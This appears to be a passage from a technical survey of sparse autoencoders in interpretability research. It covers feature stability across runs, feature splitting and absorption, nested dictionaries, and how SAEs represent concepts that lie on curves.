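They tested this explanation on artificial data with 100 known features in 32 dimensions. Eighty features had unrelated directions, and the other 20 lay in one plane. SAEs recovered the 80 almost perfectly in every run, but the features in the plane reappeared only about 25% of the time. This is expected, because so many directions in one plane badly violate the restricted isometry property. The crowding was much milder in GPT-2, where the unstable features effectively spanned about 60% of the available dimensions, compared with 80% for the stable ones. The explanation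 is plausible for GPT-2, but the artificial example exaggerates the effect.

### The same answer and the true answer

If two SAEs both recover a true direction accurately, the directions they learn must be close to each other. For example, if each learned direction has a cosine similarity of 0.95 with the true direction, their cosine similarity to each other is at least 2 × 0.95² − 1 = 0.805. A much lower similarity is therefore evidence that at least one SAE did not recover the true direction accurately.

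But a dictionary can contain all the true features and still vary between runs. Song and colleagues trained SAEs with 160 features on artificial data that had only 80. The best 80 learned features matched the true ones with an average similarity of 0.95, while whole dictionaries from different runs had an agreement of only 0.77. The second figure includes the 80 spare features, which the first leaves out. With real data, researchers don't know the true features, so they couldn't tell which 80 to keep.

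Agreement between runs can help with this choice. Gerasimov and colleagues collected features from several SAEs, removed duplicates and built a new SAE from the features that reappeared most often. After brief further training, it reconstructed activations almost as well as an ordinary SAE, and its features were more stable. A lack of agreement can also expose features that only seem meaningful. SAEs trained on a GPT-2 with random weights had many features with convincing automatic explanations, as in earlier tests on randomized models, but few of the features reappeared across runs.

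Runs can agree closely on the wrong features, because they all share the same training loss and any bias it has. For example, an L1 penalty that favours rotated axes could lead repeated runs to the same wrong features. Song and colleagues found that agreement between runs rose with accuracy in their artificial tests, and they recommend agreement as a substitute measure when the true features are unknown. That is reasonable for sparse features that are mostly independent, as theirs were. Where features often occur together, a stable result may reflect only a consistent bias in the method.

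## Separation without a list of true concepts

Even if every training run returned the same features, researchers would still have to decide whether those features were too broad or too narrow. A concept can be as broad as punctuation or as narrow as a comma inside a date. For Shapes3D, the parameters of the program that drew the images define the right concepts, but ordinary text has no such reference.

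### When one feature becomes three

Bricken and colleagues ran into this problem when they trained dictionaries of several sizes on the same transformer. The smallest, with 512 features, had one feature for base64, a way of writing computer data as letters and digits. The dictionary with 4,096 features had three, and the one with 16,384 had many more, a pattern they called feature splitting.

Two of the three features were easy to tell apart, since one responded mainly to letters and the other to digits. This difference affects next-token prediction because adjacent digits share a token, so the token after a digit token usually starts with a letter. The digit feature therefore gave much less support to digits as the next token. The third feature made no sense until the researchers noticed that it responded to the token "ICAgICAg", which encodes six spaces. It was active on base64 strings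 that encode readable text.

The broad feature and the three narrow ones are all monosemantic by the usual definition, because each responds to one thing a person can name. The narrow features explain the model's predictions better, since the broad one doesn't distinguish letters from digits, which lead to different next tokens. But a researcher who only wants to know whether a passage contains base64 needs the broad one. Label-free scores don't settle the choice either, because many of them are higher for features that respond to similar inputs, which favours narrow features whether or not they are more useful.

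A broad feature in one dictionary can split into narrower ones in a larger dictionary. The smallest dictionary had a feature for "the" in mathematical prose, which made words such as "denominator" and "theorem" more likely. A larger one had a version for machine learning, which did the same for "dataset" and "classifier". But features sometimes merged as well, so the dictionaries do not form a tree in which every narrow feature is a subdivision of a broad one.

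### Why sparsity can favour the wrong units

A larger dictionary splits features partly because this can make the code sparser. Suppose that concept A is present in 10% of inputs and concept B in 3%, always together with A. A might be "starts with S", for example, and B the word "short". Two codes can describe these inputs equally well:

| Input | Share of inputs | Active features in the code {A, B} | Active features in the code {A without B, A with B} |
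|---|---|---|---|
| A alone | 7% | A | A without B |
| A and B | 3% | A and B | A with B |
| Neither | 90% | None | None |
| Average number active | | 0.13 | 0.10 |

The second code is sparser, but its first feature does not activate on 30% of the inputs that contain A. This is hard to notice because every input that does activate the feature contains A, so a researcher who looked only at those inputs would name the feature "A".

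Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, named this failure feature absorption and proved that sparsity encourages it. Let a and b be perpendicular directions of length 1 for the two concepts, and let δ be the degree of absorption, from 0 to 1. The feature for A reads along a − δb and writes along a. The feature for B reads along b and writes along b + δa. When both concepts are present, the activation is a + b and the features have the values 1 − δ and 1. The decoder then returns

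(1 − δ)a + (b + δa) = a + b.

The reconstruction is perfect for every δ, but the average sum of the feature values is 0.07 + 0.03(2 − δ), which falls from 0.13 to 0.10 as δ rises from 0 to 1. If the penalty also weights each value by the length of its direction, as in the SAEs of Templeton and colleagues, the weighted sum falls only to about 0.112, so the incentive to raise δ is weaker but still present.

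Absorption can occur without superposition. Chanin and colleagues trained an SAE on four features with perpendicular directions in 50 dimensions, and it recovered all four when they were independent. When a narrower feature appeared only alongside a broader one, the SAE absorbed the broader feature into the narrower one. A milder form appeared when the narrower feature occurred by itself 5% of the time. The SAE feature for the broader concept then had a value of 1 when that concept was alone and 0.67 when both were present.

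### Words that start with S

Chanin and colleagues looked for absorption in language models using the first letter of a word, a concept that a program can label. They prompted Gemma-2-2B with a few words and their first letters, followed by a new word whose first letter the model had to give. They trained a linear probe for each letter on the model's activations and found the SAE feature whose encoder direction best matched each probe. None of the SAEs identified first letters as well as the probes.

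One SAE had a feature that seemed to respond to words starting with S, but on "short" it was inactive and a feature for variants of the word "short" was active instead. This second feature's direction had a cosine similarity of 0.12 with the probe for S, about a fifth of the main S feature's. But it activated about five times as strongly, so it added a similar amount of the "starts with S" direction.

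Removing the "short" feature reduced the model's preference for the right letter far more than removing any other feature did. This effect disappeared when the researchers first removed the part of the feature's direction that lay along the probe. The model was therefore still using the fact that "short" starts with S, although the feature for S was off. Absorption may also explain why Bricken and colleagues' Arabic feature missed the prefix "al-" in places where another Arabic feature was active.

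Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones, and it was more common in wider and sparser dictionaries. They probably underestimated it, because they counted a case only if the main feature was completely inactive and one other feature had a much larger effect than the rest. They did not count ordinary splitting as a fault. For example, one SAE had separate features for words starting with "L" and with "l", and anyone who wants the broader concept can combine them.

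### Combinations of independent concepts

Sparsity can also favour combining unrelated concepts. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of three colours and three shapes. A dictionary of six features can describe a blue square with two active features, "blue" and "square", while a dictionary of nine can have a feature for every combination and needs only one active at a time.

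The same reasoning applies to Shapes3D. The code with 57 yes-or-no features has six active for each image. Another code could use 1,000 features for the combinations of the three hues and 480 for the combinations of scale, shape and orientation, with two active for each image. At the extreme, a code could have 480,000 features, one for each image, with only one active at a time. In all three codes, each feature would respond to one thing that a person could describe. The last code is best if sparsity is the only criterion, and only the limited size of the dictionary rules it out.

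A toy experiment from 2024 suggests that SAEs learn such combinations. Each input contained one of two features from a first set, like colours, and one of two from a second set, like shapes, and the features' strengths varied independently. The SAEs almost always learned the four combinations. When three quarters of the inputs contained only a single feature, more SAEs found the separate features, but they still did not do so reliably.

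In another version of the experiment, the two features in an input always had equal strength. Readers objected that such data contained only the four combinations at different strengths, so the SAEs had arguably found the true features, and the experimenter agreed. It can therefore be unclear which features an SAE should find, even when the data is invented.

### Comparing dictionaries of different sizes

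Bricken and colleagues conjectured that a dictionary of unlimited size would contain an ideal set of "true features", and that smaller dictionaries capture the same information with less specific features. Leask and colleagues tested this with eight SAEs for GPT-2 Small, ranging from 768 to 98,304 features, and two for Gemma-2-2B.

Their first method, stitching, adds features from a larger SAE to a smaller one. If the reconstruction improves, the feature carries information that the smaller SAE lacked. If it gets worse, the smaller SAE already represented that information, so the addition counts it twice. Testing every combination would take too long, so they sorted features by direction. For GPT-2, they called a feature novel if its cosine similarity to every feature in the smaller SAE was below 0.7.

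By this rule, 657 of the 1,536 features in one SAE were novel compared with the SAE half its size. One novel feature was active on the phrase "make sure", and the nearest features in the smaller SAE had a similarity of only about 0.3. Smaller dictionaries therefore miss some features, which splitting alone cannot explain. The other features in the larger SAE could replace similar ones in the smaller SAE and usually made the code sparser. Some resembled several of the smaller SAE's features, as a feature for blue squares would resemble both "blue" and "square".

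To see whether large dictionaries contain such combinations, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE on the 49,152 decoder directions of a large GPT-2 SAE. This "meta-SAE" had 2,304 features and used about four of them to rebuild each direction. It broke down a feature for Albert Einstein into parts that included scientists, famous people, Germany and words starting with E. Absorption would produce the part for words starting with E, since a feature for Einstein can encode the first letter just as the "short" feature did.

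Given descriptions of the parts, GPT-4o-mini also picked the original feature out of five candidates 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. The parts resembled the features of ordinary SAEs of similar size. Leask and colleagues concluded that no dictionary size gives a complete list of indivisible features, and that researchers should choose the size that suits their task.

There is strong evidence that small dictionaries are incomplete, but the evidence that large ones contain divisible features is harder to interpret, because the meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the directions. A concept can also have parts and still be a useful unit. A bachelor is an unmarried man, for example, but a model might still use "bachelor" as a single feature. Showing that "Einstein" is the wrong unit would require evidence that later layers respond only to its parts.

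### Nested dictionaries

In *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025) tried to keep broad and narrow features in the same dictionary. Their Matryoshka SAE contains several dictionaries, each inside the next. The largest of their five had 65,536 features, and the others consisted of its first 2,048, 6,144, 14,336 and 30,720. Each dictionary has to reconstruct the activation using only its own features, and the training loss adds up the errors of all five.

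The example of A and B shows why this discourages absorption. Suppose the inner dictionary has room for only one of the two features. If that feature is active whenever A is present, the inner reconstruction misses only B, on 3% of inputs, and the average squared error is 0.03. If the feature skips the inputs that contain B, the inner reconstruction misses both concepts on those inputs, and the error doubles to 0.06. This added error can outweigh the sparsity gained through absorption.

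On Gemma-2-2B, with an average of 40 active features, the absorption rate was 0.05 for the nested SAE and 0.49 for an ordinary BatchTopK SAE. The nested SAE needed an average of one feature for each first letter, compared with three for the ordinary SAE. In a model trained on children's stories, the nested SAE's general feature for female words stayed active on the names Lily and Sue. An ordinary SAE had developed separate features for these names, and its general feature did not activate on them. Removing a concept's features from the nested SAE also did less damage to other concepts.

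The nested SAE had modest drawbacks. It explained 70% of the variance in the activations instead of 72%, and took about 50% longer to train. Bussmann and colleagues argue that absorption results from the usual training loss and is not a fundamental limit of SAEs, and their results support this.

Nesting, however, keeps both the general feature and the narrower ones without determining which level is right, and the researcher still chooses the sizes of the inner dictionaries. The broad-to-narrow order also suits hierarchical concepts better than it suits the splitting and merging that Bricken and colleagues observed. According to *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), nesting does not guarantee that the same useful features reappear in different training runs or at different levels of sparsity.

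### Concepts that lie on a curve

Some concepts take a value instead of being present or absent. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024) reports that GPT-2 and Mistral 7B arrange the days of the week in a circle, and the months of the year in another. Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B use these circles for calendar arithmetic, such as finding which day is two days after Saturday. On a circle of seven days, adding two days is a rotation by two sevenths of a turn.

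Two dense coordinates, such as the sine and cosine of the angle, are enough to describe a circle, but an SAE's penalty can favour a code with more features. Suppose the seven days of the week are evenly spaced on a circle of radius 1. SAE feature values can't be negative, so describing the circle with two axes takes four features, one for each end of each axis. Their values add up to 1.27 on average across the seven days. If each day has its own feature instead, only one feature is active at a time, with a value of 1, so the penalty is lower.

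For a continuous quantity, no particular number of features is natural. Suppose the features are evenly spaced around the circle and only one can be active at a time. With eight features, the average error is about 5% of the activation's squared length. With 16 it is about 1.3%, and each further doubling cuts it to roughly a quarter. A larger dictionary can therefore always reduce the error by dividing the curve more finely, so splitting need not end at a set of true features.

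Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, found a curve of this kind in Claude 3.5 Haiku. To decide where to break a line in text of fixed width, the model must keep a running count of characters. They found that the counts lie along curves in a few dimensions, and that families of sparse features divide these curves into segments. They compare these features to place cells, brain cells that are each active when an animal is in one part of its surroundings.

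T-Tech's *chasing the counting manifold in open llms* repeats the study on openly available models and also finds SAE features whose activity rises and then falls around a particular position in the line. Automatic labels often missed these features' role in counting. Any method that describes features one at a time is likely to fail this way, because a feature for one stretch of the count makes sense only alongside the features for the other stretches.

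### How SAEs divide up a curve

In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) studied such structures more generally. A manifold here is a curve or curved surface with few dimensions. The researchers first confirmed that the manifolds affect what the model does. When they moved an activation in Llama 3.1 8B from the average for "Wednesday" to the average for "Thursday", the model's predictions changed smoothly.

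An SAE can represent a manifold in several ways. In capture, a small fixed group of features is active everywhere on the manifold and spans the space that contains it, as a sine and cosine would for a circle. In shattering, different features cover different regions with almost no overlap. In dilution, many redundant features overlap, and no small group is enough to represent the manifold. In tests with 48 artificial manifolds, SAEs captured them best when about four features were active. With fewer, they tended to shatter the manifolds, and with more, they diluted them.

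The researchers then trained five types of SAE on Llama, including nested ones. Matching an SAE's reconstruction of a manifold took considerably more features than the manifold had dimensions. In this result, called dilution, the features neither form a compact group nor divide the manifold cleanly into segments, which is the least convenient outcome for a researcher.

Most of the SAEs represented calendar years with features for the last digit and features for the decade. This code can identify 100 years with only 20 features, ten of each kind. But it treats 1987 as a combination of "the 1980s" and "ends in 7" instead of as a point on a timeline. Both descriptions are easy to understand, and neither is obviously the true one.

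Finding which features belong together is also difficult. Comparing their decoder directions worked poorly, because features for different parts of a curve can point in quite different directions. Bhalla and colleagues had more success grouping features by whether they tend to be active together or to exclude one another. Without labels, this revealed groups for temperature and colour, and an unexpected one for the degree of measurement error in scientific text. They still consider such grouping an unreliable workaround, because many features respond to more than one structure.

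Grouping also matters to the previous section's question of uniqueness. Two training runs could divide the same curve at different points and so produce different features, even though both represent it equally well.

### Treating the whole curve as one feature

Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025), in *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*, propose defining a feature more broadly, as a set of possible values with a distance between them. An input either lacks the feature or has one of its values. A feature that is only on or off has a single value, a hierarchy has values arranged in a tree, and the date has 365 values arranged in a circle.

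This definition brings the two goals closer together. Most text does not mention a date, so the feature is usually absent, like a sparse feature in an SAE. When a date is present, its value varies like a factor in a disentangled code. "One concept" then means the date as a whole, not a single date such as 1 January or one of the two coordinates of a circle.

Modell and colleagues tested how well the definition fits real models. They ordered GPT-2's activations for the years 1900 to 1999 by position along the curve the activations formed, and this order matched the calendar with a rank correlation above 0.99. But the curve was far from straight. They also found that the circles for days and months, which look flat from one angle, bend through a third dimension.

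Such bending can be useful because each layer of a network reads its input mainly through linear operations. If a number z is stored along a straight line, a linear operation can recover only z, up to scale and a constant. If the curve bends so that its coordinates also include z², a later layer can read z² as well. Strict compactness demands a single coordinate per concept, so enforcing it could remove something the model uses.

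In *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning*, Huang and Hahn (2025) look for such groups without labels. They assume that a model has something like variables, each of which takes one value at a time. For instance, if the subject of a sentence is Alice, it can't also be Bob. Features for different values of the same variable can safely share dimensions because they are never active together.

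Their method rotates the activation space and cuts it into blocks of coordinates. It chooses the rotation that brings each activation as close as possible to its nearest neighbour within each block. A block that mixes two variables contains many more combinations of values, so its points lie further apart. During training, the method merges blocks that still share too much information. On a toy network that stored two groups of 20 features in 12 dimensions, it separated the groups almost perfectly.

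Huang and Hahn evaluated their method on GPT-2 with five tests based on earlier analyses of how the model performs certain tasks. In each test, they changed one piece of information and measured how concentrated the effect was in a single block, with higher scores meaning more concentrated. Their method averaged 0.71, compared with 0.56 for the best alternative and 0.21 for random blocks. The same principle, applied to the 57-feature code for Shapes3D, would group the ten object hues together because an object never has two, and so would lead back to the six factors.

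Researchers can still disagree about whether a group is one variable or several separate concepts. *Spokes, not a Ring* (2026) questions whether weekdays form a circle. It examines Llama 3.1 8B on sentences that express uncertainty between two days, such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves." Such sentences are a good test because the point halfway along the circle from Monday to Wednesday represents Tuesday, not uncertainty between Monday and Wednesday. If each day has its own direction, the model can mix two days without implying the one between them, and seven separate features would be a reasonable description.

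### What should decide the grain?

One answer is that the model's computation determines the true features, whether or not researchers can find them. The first-letter experiment supports this for at least one concept. Removing the "starts with S" component from the "short" feature eliminated the feature's effect on spelling, so the model was using that component even though the SAE had hidden it. The calendar arithmetic also supports this, because the model rotates the whole circle instead of treating the days as seven unrelated items.

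But each of these experiments concerns one task, and a model may use the same information at several levels. It can treat "Friday" as a position in the week when adding days and as a word with its own associations elsewhere. Similarly, the broad feature for "the" made general mathematical nouns more likely, while the narrow ones made more specific nouns more likely. Nobody has shown that a single list of concepts can describe all of a model's computations, and Leask and colleagues are unsure whether one exists.

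Leask and colleagues recommend choosing features to suit the purpose. Someone monitoring a model for deception needs a broad feature that does not miss particular kinds of deception, while someone explaining a single prediction may need a narrow one. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe how the same information can help with one purpose and hinder another. Information about a text's language helps steer a model's output into that language, but it interferes when a search system has to match texts by meaning, so one method removes it.

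The idea that grain depends on purpose is convincing for splitting, which often produces features that are just too narrow or too broad for a particular use. It should not be a reason to accept absorption, which produces features that are wrong for almost any use, such as one for "starts with S, except in 'short'".

The remaining option is to choose a task and use its labels as the list of true concepts. This is the most reliable option when labels are available. Chanin and colleagues could detect absorption only because a program can check the first letter of any word, and their supervised probes outperformed the SAE features. Mueller and colleagues also used labels to show that the SAEs they tested had low compactness. But a list of labels contains only what someone thought to include, and few people would have listed base64 strings that encode readable text. Labels can also fail to match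 the concepts a model uses, as when researchers looked for black and white pieces in Othello-GPT.

In practice, unsupervised methods are best for suggesting features, and labels are best for testing them. Experiments on the model can then show whether it uses the broad concept, the narrow one or both. Together, these methods give defensible answers about particular concepts, but not the complete list of true features that Bricken and colleagues conjectured.

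### The few-factor ideal without its labels

Disentanglement seems to avoid these problems only because its datasets come with labelled factors. Without the labels, one could describe position in dSprites by horizontal and vertical coordinates or by distance and angle from the centre. Car identity in Cars3D is a single factor, but a buyer would probably divide it into make, body shape and colour. Locatello and colleagues' theorem shows that choosing between such descriptions requires assumptions beyond the distribution of the images.

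The strength of the penalty also affects how finely a beta-VAE divides the data, much as dictionary size does for an SAE. Burgess and colleagues' simplified model learned factors one after another as the information limit rose, so a researcher who stopped early would have found fewer of them. A VAE can even split a single factor between latents, as in Cheng and colleagues' experiment, where two latents divided up object hue.

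Such ambiguities are less of a problem with ten latents, because a researcher can inspect every traversal and judge by eye how fine-grained the features should be. Nobody can do this for millions of features, so the training loss and the dictionary size determine the grain instead.
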